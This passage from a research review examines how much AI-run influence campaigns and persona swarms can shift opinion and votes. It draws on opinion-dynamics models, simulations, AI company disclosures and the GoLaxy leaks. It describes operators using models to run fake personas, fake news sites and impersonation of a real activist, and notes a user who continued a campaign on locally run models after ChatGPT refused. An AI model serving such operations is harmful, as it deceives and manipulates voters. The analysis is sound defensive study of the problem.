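| Week | Opponents posting if each point silences 2% | Opponents posting if each point silences 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 490 | 471 |
| 3 | 485 | 425 |
| 4 | 483 | 350 |
| 5 | 481 | 206 |
| 6 | 481 | 0 |

Under the milder rule, the number of opponents posting settles at 480, so the 20 personas silence 20 people. Under the stricter rule, they silence all 500. The outcome changes at roughly 3%, above which the number of opponents posting keeps falling to zero instead of levelling off. The personas only start the decline, and the rest of it follows from the assumption that people are very sensitive to being slightly outnumbered. Above 4%, even a single persona would eventually silence all the town's opponents.

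The result also depends on the even split. If the town had started with 530 opponents and 470 supporters, the personas would have raised the supporters' total only to 490. Under the stricter rule, the real supporters would then have fallen silent instead of the opponents. Nobody in the model changes their mind, so all 500 opponents in the evenly split town could still vote against the dam in a secret ballot.

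*Are social bots a real threat?* (2019) uses a more detailed model in which people are connected in a network. In a highly polarised setting, bots making up 2% to 4% of the network could be enough to tip the apparent climate of opinion in two out of three cases. The result depended on where the bots were in the network and how densely people were connected. The model does not show how often real communities meet these conditions.

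In experiments with real people, the share needed has been much larger. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) had groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a face in a photograph, then added people instructed to push a different name. The new name tended to take over once these people made up about a quarter of the group. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape to one another for 40 rounds. When agents were an eighth of the group, the humans' way of describing the shape won. At a third, the group had trouble agreeing, and at three quarters the agents' descriptions took over. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but gradually adopted it as it became common.

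Those agents weren't trying to win, and few people have strong feelings about the name of a shape. People are likely to defend their politics harder, so an operator would need a larger share of the accounts. But a persona can post far more often than a person, so 5% of the accounts could write a quarter of the posts.

### Models in which people change their minds

Other models let opinions themselves change. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) builds on a model in which each person repeatedly averages their original opinion, weighted by their stubbornness, with the opinions they see around them. The paper studies AI tools that edit people's posts, and it compares the tools' bias to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. A persona could act as a visible neighbor of the same kind.

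Suppose the average opinion on the dam starts at 50 out of 100, and 3% of the opinions each person sees come from personas that always say 100. If people give half the weight to their original opinion, the average settles at 51.5. If they give it only 5%, the average rises to 68. If they give it none, everyone eventually reaches 100. The same personas can therefore have almost any effect, depending on the weight the modeller has to choose.

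Keijzer and Mäs, in *The strength of weak bots* (2021), use a model to explain how bots might spread falsehoods despite having little direct contact with people. In the model, a bot that changes its followers' views only slightly leaves them similar enough to their friends to keep influencing those friends, while a more forceful bot might cut its followers off from everyone else. This indirect spread could happen in reality, but researchers would have trouble finding it by studying only the people whom bots contact directly.

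### Simulated citizens

In 2026, several research groups replaced the simple rules in these models with language models that play the citizens. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) simulated a platform with 10,000 citizens and 1,000 accounts run by an influence operation. The operation went through ten phases, from studying its audience to adjusting its tactics. The researchers compared each of 13 runs with a matching run without the operation. On a scale from 0 to 10, the operation raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each. In a separate set of runs, it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34.

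On a 0 to 100 scale, these would be changes of 1.3 and 3.4 points. They depend heavily on the researchers' settings, even though they look realistic for a campaign. When a simulated citizen sees a post, a language model scores how persuasive it is. The software then multiplies that score by six other factors, including the citizen's trust in the source and a rate that the researchers choose in advance. Doubling that rate would double a post's effect, for example from 0.02 points to 0.04. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

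The simulated operation was also very large, with one fake account for every ten citizens. At that ratio, an operation aimed at Facebook's roughly 250 million adult users in the United States would need 25 million personas. Even at that ratio, only about half of the simulated citizens had any recorded interaction with the operation.

Other simulations show how instructions can produce a result that looks like human behaviour. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), most of the AI agents received a private opinion, a false belief about what the group thought and the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in". Across groups of 10 to 40 agents, between 55% and 65% conformed. People who join an online argument have no such instruction and may not want to fit in. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) was more realistic because it gave its simulated citizens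 profiles from real Reddit discussions, but it assumed that people who had expressed varied opinions in the past were easier to persuade.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated citizens with real ones. In the study, 391 people gave their opinion on basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs, read some comments and gave their opinion again. The researchers then gave a language model each person's profile, starting opinion and the comments they had read, and asked it to answer as that person. The models struggled to reproduce how people's opinions changed. Until models do better, researchers can use simulations to test software that detects swarms, or to find out which assumptions matter, but not to measure how many real people would change their minds.

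### Friends, rival operations and suspicion

One reply to the swarm argument is that people care more about what their friends think than what strangers think. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US elections. Users who saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already voted were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no reminder. The same reminder without friends' faces had no measurable effect. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* also describes a Bosnian study which found that people conform more to members of their own group than to outsiders.

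This makes it less likely that a thousand unknown accounts can outweigh a few friends. But the commenters in Donati and Song's experiment were strangers and still had an effect. A persona can also claim to belong to the reader's group, as the IRA's fake Tennessee Republican account did. After a year of friendly conversation, the reader may no longer see the persona as a stranger. Nobody has tested how much influence it would have by then.

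Rival operations might also cancel each other out. In the town with the dam, 20 personas on the other side would have made the count 520 to 520, and nobody would have gone quiet. That works if the operations are about the same size and reach the same people. A government that controls the local platforms may face no rival at all, and few operators may bother with a small language. Two operations could also each dominate a different community, leading both sides to believe nearly everyone agreed with them. The effects might cancel out in the national average while the two communities moved further apart.

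People may also learn to distrust apparent majorities if they suspect that many of the accounts are fake. Some participants in Lee and Lee's study reacted this way to agents that seemed coordinated. Warnings can also help. In *Protecting Against Disinformation*, an experiment with 534 people, Boman (2023) found that warning people about astroturfing worked better than saying nothing. But of the three kinds of warning Zerback and Töpfl tested, the only one that worked was the one that rebutted the arguments the fake comments would use, and its effect didn't last. An organisation would therefore have to know in advance what the personas would argue, and keep repeating the warning.

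General suspicion needs no such preparation, but it also affects real people. Schroeder and colleagues expect that as trust falls, readers will rely more on follower counts, verification badges and fame, which favours celebrities and politicians over ordinary people. Some users will move to private groups, where they may have better conversations but meet fewer opposing views. Others will accuse real opponents of being bots. A government could then dismiss a genuine protest movement as fake accounts, and people who had never met any of the protesters would struggle to tell whether that was true.

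## What have campaigns that used AI achieved so far?

Influence operations have used language models since at least 2023. AI companies and outside investigators have exposed many of these campaigns, and few real people responded to most of them. But the investigators could usually measure only views, likes and reposts, not changes in opinion.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often rate an operation's spread on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised and the Brookings Institution published in 2020. In September 2026, Anthropic described nine operations that had used its Claude models. OpenAI described others, which had used ChatGPT, in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August). The table shows how the two companies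 rated most of these operations.

| Category | How far the content spread | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan posts praising a minister; Chinese posts about US data centres and tariffs |
| Two | Several communities or several platforms, but not both | A French agency's fake news sites; a Malaysian election platform; an Iranian exile group |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian state propaganda offices; fake news in Bangladesh; a campaign for the United Arab Emirates; the Russian network Rybar; a fake Russian-run think tank |
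| Four | Mainstream media | A radio station in the Central African Republic; a campaign for an alleged cult leader in Argentina; pro-Russian articles in African news outlets |
| Five | Celebrities repeat it | None |
| Six | It leads to a change in policy or a call for violence | None |

The categories don't measure audience size. The Argentine campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom police had arrested as an alleged cult leader. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and got fewer than ten reactions per post. But regional news sites apparently published some of its articles, so OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI rated that network lower because it saw no mainstream outlet repeat the content.

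The categories also don't measure whether a campaign persuades anyone. A false story on the evening news is Category Four even if no viewer believes it, and a persona that over a year persuades forty people in one town not to vote may stay in Category One.

One of Anthropic's cases comes close to that second example. People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise an AI was involved. They may well have trusted these messages more than they would a thousand posts from strangers, but the operation is only in Category Two.

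*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns meant to go viral, and proposes a framework that also covers personal relationships and community membership. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) goes further and argues that influence can be assessed only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the campaign. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made that comparison for any operation in the table.

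### What researchers expected in 2023

In their January 2023 report on language models and influence operations, Goldstein and colleagues predicted that more groups would run campaigns and that more of them would hire outside firms. They expected the campaigns to become larger and cheaper, and the messages more persuasive and harder to detect.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) compared these predictions with nine case studies in *Cheap Tricks*, a paper for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. They found that the predictions about scale had come true. CopyCop, a Russian operation that uses language models to rewrite news articles, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, had produced more than 4,500 videos with artificial voices by 2023.

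The campaigns' content was much worse than researchers had expected. Some of CopyCop's sites published articles that still contained instructions to the language model. Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, used artificial newsreaders whose lips didn't match their words. Another Chinese network rewrote articles from the state broadcaster CGTN to hide their origin, but left the CGTN logo on some pictures. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that AI had made influence operations cheaper and faster, but that few real people engaged with them.

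Meta reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 elections. It found that the effect of AI-made disinformation on its platforms was modest and limited in scope, although many people had feared there would be a great deal of it.

Some of the evidence is harder to interpret. Shadow Play's channels collected 120 million views, a lot for an operation that supposedly failed, although Sadek and Fulde-Hardy doubt that it won much real engagement. CopyCop's posts also got little engagement, but the French agency that monitors foreign interference judged that the operation had become very visible. Both assessments could be right, because people can make a fake article well known by repeating its claim without linking to it.

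The prediction that campaigns would become harder to detect is the most difficult to check, because if it came true, Graphika's case studies would be missing the campaigns that best avoided detection.

### A fake newspaper before and after AI

The best evidence of how AI changes a single operation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as a Washington newspaper. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Most of its articles were filler to make the site look real, so the operators could use it to spread invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine.

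Until September 2023, the site copied its filler almost word for word from other outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it began publishing rewritten articles instead, and one of the first included a note naming OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this sudden change to compare the site before and after it adopted AI, drawing on 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

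After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The operators had slowed down in the two months before it, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline to avoid overstating the increase. They can't rule out that the operators also hired more people or changed their plans in September.

The articles also covered a wider mix of subjects. Wack and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when an article sticks to one topic and high when it mixes several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they call it almost double. This measures the mix within a typical article, not the range of the whole site. The site's sources are better evidence of breadth, because AI let the operators translate Russian state media and rewrite ordinary news reports with the slant they wanted. Some published articles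 still included AI-generated notes confirming that the text favoured Republicans or took a cynical tone about NATO.

To test whether the new articles were more persuasive, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 Americans. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after, and asked participants how far they agreed with each article's main claim. Both sets persuaded people. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the website about equally credible in both periods.

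About 440 people read each set of articles, so a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.13 SD, and the survey could have missed a small change in either direction. The comparison was also hard for an early model, because professional propagandists and journalists wrote the older articles. GPT-3 matched them while writing much faster. Newer models might do better, as they have in some of the persuasion experiments.

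The extra articles could increase the site's influence only if they attracted more readers, and Wack and colleagues had no data on its readership. They report that tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of the site's invented stories on social media. The story claimed that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts.

The yacht story was probably more successful than anything in the table above. But DC Weekly used the model mainly to rewrite other people's news, and most of the thousands of articles this produced were meant to make a few false ones look respectable. AI may have helped the yacht story by making the site more convincing, but the story might have spread just as far from the old version of the site, which readers found about equally credible.

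### Seventy websites and a radio station

Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no response from real people. One example is the French advertising agency that ran about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles, or about 127 per site. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles and shared them. The agency apparently worked for whoever paid, because it sometimes rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

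The network concentrated on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It published 318 articles about Congo, which mostly supported the Congolese government, but Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for them. In the first few weeks, most of the fake personas following the sites' accounts were connected with Congo. Anthropic found no evidence that the content had spread beyond the network and put the operation in Category Two.

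Anthropic says that it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, but this only partly explains why the sites apparently found hardly any readers. The agency registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the sites had at least a few months to attract readers.

A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points to turn into scripts, briefings and social media posts for the station Radio Lengo Songo, in the style of a local journalist. According to an investigation by All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The station broadcast the material every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets repeated it. Anthropic put the operation in Category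 Four.

The two operations used much the same technology to write similar text. The radio station reached more people because it already had a frequency, a staff and regular listeners when it started using Claude, whereas the French agency had to attract readers to 70 unknown websites. The station could also reach people who don't use the internet, who make up most of the Central African Republic's population.

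This was not unusual for a Russian operation. Georgetown McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained* describes research by Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, who argue that well-resourced states now combine broadcasters, diplomats' accounts, state news sites and covert personas in the same campaign. A model can write for them all, and the personas don't have to attract an audience on their own.

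It is much less clear how much AI added to the station's influence. Foreign broadcasts changed votes in Ukraine and Croatia, so Radio Lengo Songo may well influence its listeners. But it would have broadcast pro-Russian news without Claude, as it presumably had for years. Claude mostly reduced the operator's workload. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, and scored the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss.

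Anthropic found the same pattern in Russian state media, where four people used Claude to write or translate material for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. Some of it was broadcast. In the Moldovan case, the one Telegram post that Anthropic could match exactly to Claude's text had about 2,000 views.

### Popular accounts and real newspapers

In the Rybar case, OpenAI found an unusually direct comparison between accounts posting AI-written text. One user had ChatGPT write seven posts in a single batch, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers.

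The posts were not identical, so their wording may explain some of the difference. But wording alone is very unlikely to multiply an audience by 2,600, and the number of followers is a simpler explanation for most of the gap. Ten thousand accounts like the one with 827 followers would get 570,000 views if every post did equally well, though many of those views might come from fake accounts in the same network.

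Some operators found an audience by getting real newspapers to publish their work. A user who was probably in Russia had ChatGPT write long articles about African politics, many of which appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that he exists. The articles reached mainstream African news sites, which put the operation in Category Four, but OpenAI couldn't say how many people had read them. The operation's most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none.

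In August 2026, OpenAI described another invented authority, the International Burke Institute. This supposed think tank in Israel published a "sovereignty index" in which it flattered Russia and criticised Western countries. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Russian users had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute's website. Most of these posts got few views, although the operators also ran Telegram channels with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

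Other campaigns hardly tried to reach anyone new. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false news stories in favour of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. He aimed his videos at villagers who already supported it. The videos could have made these villagers angrier or more hopeful, but were unlikely to win the party many new supporters.

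The Chinese posts about data centres stayed in Category One, with little or no engagement. They complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, which many Americans already believed, and linked to real news reports. If opposition to data centres grows, the people behind the posts could easily claim credit for it. OpenAI, which needs data centres for its own business, found no evidence that the posts had changed public opinion.

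A larger Chinese effort had similar results. In February, OpenAI described a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what he called "cyber special operations". According to these reports, hundreds of staff ran thousands of fake accounts on many platforms. One campaign attacked Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. In the material OpenAI could find from that campaign, the most popular video had four views and the most popular cartoon had 108.

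Besides trying to change opinion, this operation's staff harassed Chinese dissidents abroad, which can silence people even if no ordinary reader sees the operation's posts. The staff spread a false report that one dissident had died, with pictures of his gravestone, and claimed to have filed thousands of complaints to get another's X account restricted. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted the account but did not confirm why.

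### What GoLaxy planned

The swarm argument depends on personas far more capable than those in most of these cases. The best evidence that someone has tried to build them comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson released 399 pages of its leaked files as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

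GoLaxy had about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan, and detailed files on 170 Taiwanese politicians, according to an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, summarised in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The company also planned to sort people in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 in each group. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, it also had files on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

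The plans for personas were more modest. One project was to create at least 100 personas that could talk in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English in ten prepared situations, using text, pictures, sound and video. Another part of the system was meant to coordinate hundreds of automated accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. Many earlier troll operations had more accounts, but those accounts could not hold a conversation by themselves.

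Researchers disagree about how much of this GoLaxy has used. Goldstein and Benson believe that its personas were already active in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169* lists some of the alleged campaigns. GoLaxy reportedly tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts during the 2020 dispute over Hong Kong's security law, and later used fake Facebook accounts to praise China's Covid policy. In late 2023, it allegedly advised on messages to weaken Taiwan's governing party before the election. The company denied the accusations when The New York Times asked about them.

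There is less evidence that GoLaxy has run convincing personas than that it has tracked accounts and given advice. Doublethink Lab confidently identified four accounts as GoLaxy's, partly because company engineers followed two of them. Ohlberg (2026) reports in *Outsourcing Influence* that the known accounts are at an early stage and that the fully automatic systems still seem to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy also had trouble creating personas on Facebook and complained of limited funding. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no convincing evidence of a campaign like the one in the documents.

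Some of the leaked pages seem to be a sales pitch to senior officials at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so GoLaxy had the same reason to exaggerate as the Moscow company behind Doppelgänger. Its complaints about money and Facebook are more believable, because they were unlikely to help it win a contract. In Taiwan, the governing party's candidate won the presidency in January 2024, but the party lost its majority in parliament. Neither result shows whether GoLaxy's advice had any effect.

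Ohlberg's research also explains why a company like this can survive without persuading many foreigners. Most of its industry's customers are Chinese government offices, hospitals, courts and universities that want to know when people are complaining about them online. Officials can lose their jobs if criticism gets out of hand, so they keep buying the software. Foreign campaigns grew out of this domestic business. Most of the systems still depend on human staff, and Ohlberg expects language models to help mainly with foreign languages, because the companies struggle to find enough people who write them well.

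### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Several of Anthropic's cases involved elections. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to prepare articles for Russian outlets, and spread false claims about the president, Maia Sandu. Other Russian and Moldovan sites repeated some of the articles, which made it look as though several newsrooms had confirmed them. Sandu's party kept its majority, but it might have won by more without the articles.

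The Malaysian platform was more ambitious. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build it and advertised it as "military-grade". The platform combined census and electoral data to identify sensitive subjects, such as race and religion, in each of the country's 222 constituencies. It also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. According to the company's own dashboard, these accounts generated millions of views for one senior official. Anthropic couldn't verify this figure and found no evidence that the operation had reached real communities.

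In Kenya, an operator preparing for the 2027 election had Claude write batches of 50 posts, some praising the energy minister and others claiming that the opposition was falling apart. The operator used the same method to advertise shops. Anthropic concluded that the posts had reached no real people outside the network and the campaign's own local influencers.

Unlike the NYU study of Russian trolls, none of these investigations tried to measure an effect on votes. Anthropic can't measure that effect with its own data because it sees what people ask Claude to write, but not what happens to the content after they post it elsewhere.

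### Operations that nobody has found

Skilled operators are probably harder to catch than clumsy ones, so the exposed campaigns may make influence operations look less effective than they are. Suppose that 80 of 100 operations are clumsy and 20 are skilled. If investigators find half of the clumsy ones and a tenth of the skilled ones, they will expose 40 clumsy operations and two skilled ones. Skilled operations would then be a fifth of all operations but only about a twentieth of the exposed ones.

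This bias clearly affects some of the evidence. The operators of DC Weekly revealed their use of AI by publishing the model's notes, and CopyCop made similar mistakes. An operator who read the articles before posting them would have been harder to identify. Anthropic, by contrast, says it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so the nine operations it reports are probably more sophisticated than the average one it catches, though not necessarily more sophisticated than those it misses.

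Success also makes an operation easier to notice. To change the result of a national election, personas would usually have to reach a large number of voters, and journalists and rival parties would see many of the same posts. Even if they didn't realise the accounts were fake, a sudden wave of new accounts with the same opinion would give them a reason to look. A few personas in each of several thousand local groups, or long private conversations like those of the false Iranian activist, would be easier to miss, so the lack of known successes is weak evidence that campaigns of that kind have failed.

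An AI company also sees only what people do with its own models. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, the user later returned with a report showing that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The same user's reports mention Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, that the operators ran on their own computers, where no company can monitor their use. Platforms and outside researchers may still find the posts, but they often can't tell whether a model wrote them, or which one.

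The exposed operations also used weaker models than the best now available. Anthropic found Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in its influence cases, but none of its more capable Fable or Mythos models. A better model might avoid many of the mistakes that made earlier campaigns look ridiculous. It would help less with finding an audience, which in the Rybar case seemed to depend mainly on follower numbers.

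Operations can also look weaker in company reports because the companies try to stop them. Anthropic shut down several before they could build an audience. The low reach of those operations may show that its safeguards work, or that the campaigns would have failed anyway, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. Both companies also have some interest in saying they caught a serious threat in time.

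Nobody knows how many operations remain undiscovered. The head of product at X has alleged that China controls between 5 and 10 million accounts on that platform alone, though Ohlberg does not vouch for the figure. The investigations described here identified thousands of accounts at most. If the allegation is roughly right, researchers have studied only a tiny share of the accounts. Most of the others, however, may do little more than post spam that drowns out Chinese-language news.

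Finding these campaigns may also have become harder in the United States. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA have all cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign operations with private companies. Anthropic began investigating the Central African radio station after a tip from outside researchers, and its Kenyan case after a tip from OpenAI. With fewer people sharing such tips, fewer campaigns could be exposed even if more are being run.

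## How large a shift should be expected from a large campaign?

Nobody has measured how a large campaign of automated personas affects an electorate, so any figure is a forecast. We can start from what similar campaigns have achieved and estimate how much better a new one might do, or start from the effects of language models in experiments and estimate how much of those effects would carry over to a real platform.

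The first approach depends heavily on which campaigns count as similar. If automated personas are just cheaper trolls, the natural comparison is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), whose estimated effect on Twitter users' votes was close to zero. If they are more like ordinary campaigning, the comparison is with leaflets and phone calls, which gain about 0.1 points among people contacted late in a general election but about 3 points on ballot measures. If people trust personas as they trust a television channel, the estimate could start from Fox News, which shifted the vote across whole towns by about half a point.

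The second approach avoids that choice, but experiments skip most of the steps between a post and a vote. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, tries to combine the two approaches and rates today's AI as a persuader somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. The experiments alone would support a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be happening in the world. That is sensible as a rough guide, although casual observation would miss a shift of a few tenths of a point.

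### Supply, demand and attention

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023). In *Misinformation reloaded?*, they argue that AI can make people consume more misinformation only if they already want more than they can find, and they see no sign of such unmet demand. False stories are free and plentiful, most go unnoticed, and people who want one care more about the general message than the details. Attention is also limited, so a thousand extra posts mostly compete with existing ones.

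They argue similarly that improving the quality of propaganda would have little effect, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see it. AI can also help reliable journalists. Because misleading content is so much rarer than reliable news, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to outweigh the journalists' gains.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, provide much of the evidence for this view. They object to reporting large totals without the share they represent. The IRA's posts may have reached 126 million Americans on Facebook, but they made up one in 25,000 of the posts Americans saw in their feeds. Fake news sites account for about 0.1% of Americans' media diet, including television. People who see a lot of extreme content usually seek it out. When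 the far-right social network Parler went offline in 2021, total consumption of such content did not noticeably fall, because people went to similar sites instead.

This is a strong argument against worrying about a flood of fake articles, but a weaker one against worrying about personas. A persona that joins a hunting forum reaches people who came to read about hunting, whether or not they want propaganda. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention in a footnote that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as entirely speculative. It is less speculative now that Anthropic has caught an operation using Claude to hold private conversations in a real activist's name.

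The evidence also comes mostly from rich democracies. Budak and colleagues think the effects could be larger elsewhere, partly because platforms do less to police content there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false content went to content from outside the United States. Other researchers disagree with the sceptics more broadly. Scientific American describes a "vigorous debate" among academics and mentions a *Nature* commentary arguing that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

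### Are interactive personas a different kind of campaign?

People who expect larger effects argue that earlier campaigns are a poor guide because they relied on human labour or crude bots. Schroeder and colleagues think that AI swarms could infiltrate communities and manufacture agreement within them. David Rand, who worked on both large persuasion experiments of December 2025, discussed the threat from swarms in the podcast episode *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026). He also pointed out that conversations with AI shift voters several times as much as traditional adverts. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters in August 2025 that operators could now work at a speed and scale "that we've never seen before", according to Axios.

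Felix Simon, one of the sceptics of 2023, replied to the new experiments in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that the models are persuasive but calls this the easy part. He says it is difficult to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold.

This reply works well against Nakasone's argument, since greater speed and scale mainly increase supply. It works less well against Rand's, because a more persuasive model has more effect with the same amount of attention. Schroeder and colleagues answer the reply most directly, arguing that a persona accepted in a community already has its members' attention. But nobody has shown that personas can gain such acceptance in large numbers, and the group itself writes that the swarms' "ultimate impact is not predetermined". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which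 is about Africa, considers mixed teams of people and AI more likely than fully automatic campaigns, because effective operations still rely on local networks. If every community needs a local helper, the operator has to hire people again.

Several campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI agents to text voters, which gives some idea of how many people will talk to an AI about politics. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), a partner at one texting firm says that 5 to 10% of people respond, and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) cites another campaign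 in which only 1.7% of targeted voters responded.

Tadepalli also uses the election results as evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans spent about 90% of it. If the adverts had worked, Republicans might have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is very weak evidence about personas. The spending was on adverts rather than personas, the president's party usually does badly in midterms, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point gain.

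### A worked estimate

The steps from the first section can be reduced to a short formula:

**shift = share of voters reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that persists × share that opponents don't cancel**

Here, "reached" means that a voter gave the personas about as much attention as participants gave the chatbots in experiments, so someone who scrolled past a post doesn't count.

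For a presidential race, an effect of 3 points on a 0 to 100 preference scale is a fairly generous assumption, twice the average effect of each American chatbot in the 2024 experiment. On less familiar policies, effects of about 10 points are common. If a third of the effect lasts until election day and nobody argues back, the average voter's rating would shift as follows.

| Share of voters reached | Shift with an effect of 3 | Shift with an effect of 10 |
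|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Everyone | 1 | 3.3 |

The top row is probably closest to what most large campaigns would achieve. In 2016, a tenth of Twitter users received nearly all the IRA's posts, and about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so roughly 2% of adults received more than a few of them. The share of people who answered campaign texts was often about as low, and so was the share who started a conversation after seeing a researcher's advert on Facebook or Instagram. Reaching 10% of voters would be extraordinary for accounts that start with no audience.

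A reasonable estimate for a presidential election is therefore a shift of 0.01 to 0.02 scale points, or about 0.1 if the campaign goes extremely well. The same campaign might shift opinion by 0.03 to 0.3 points on a policy that few people have thought about.

### From scale points to votes

The shift is measured in points on a preference scale. To convert it into votes, a researcher would need to know how many voters are close to switching, whether the personas reached those voters, and how many of them will turn out.

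Suppose that 5% of voters rate the candidates between 45 and 55 and are spread evenly over those ten points, so that each point contains 0.5% of voters. In a country of one million voters, a campaign reaches 100,000 people and moves each of them up by one point, and the shift lasts. Of those reached, 0.5% cross the middle of the scale, so 500 people switch. That is 0.05% of the electorate, half the figure you would get by treating the average shift of 0.1 points across all voters as a percentage of voters who switch.

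In real experiments, people move by different amounts, and some make large jumps. The American chatbots each moved ratings by about 1.5 points and voting intentions by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, so one scale point corresponded to roughly one percentage point. In Canada and Poland, ten scale points corresponded to 6 to 10 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues found a higher rate for universal basic income. Their open argument moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, and changed 21% of the hypothetical votes on a payment of $1,500 a month. But they counted neutral answers as votes against, so someone who went from neutral to mildly supportive became a new vote in favour, even though a real voter in that position might not vote.

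If one scale point equals one percentage point, a campaign that reaches 10% of voters in a presidential race changes vote shares by 0.1 points and the margin by 0.2. In Wisconsin in 2016, about 3,000 people would have switched their votes, but Clinton needed about 11,400 to switch to win the state.

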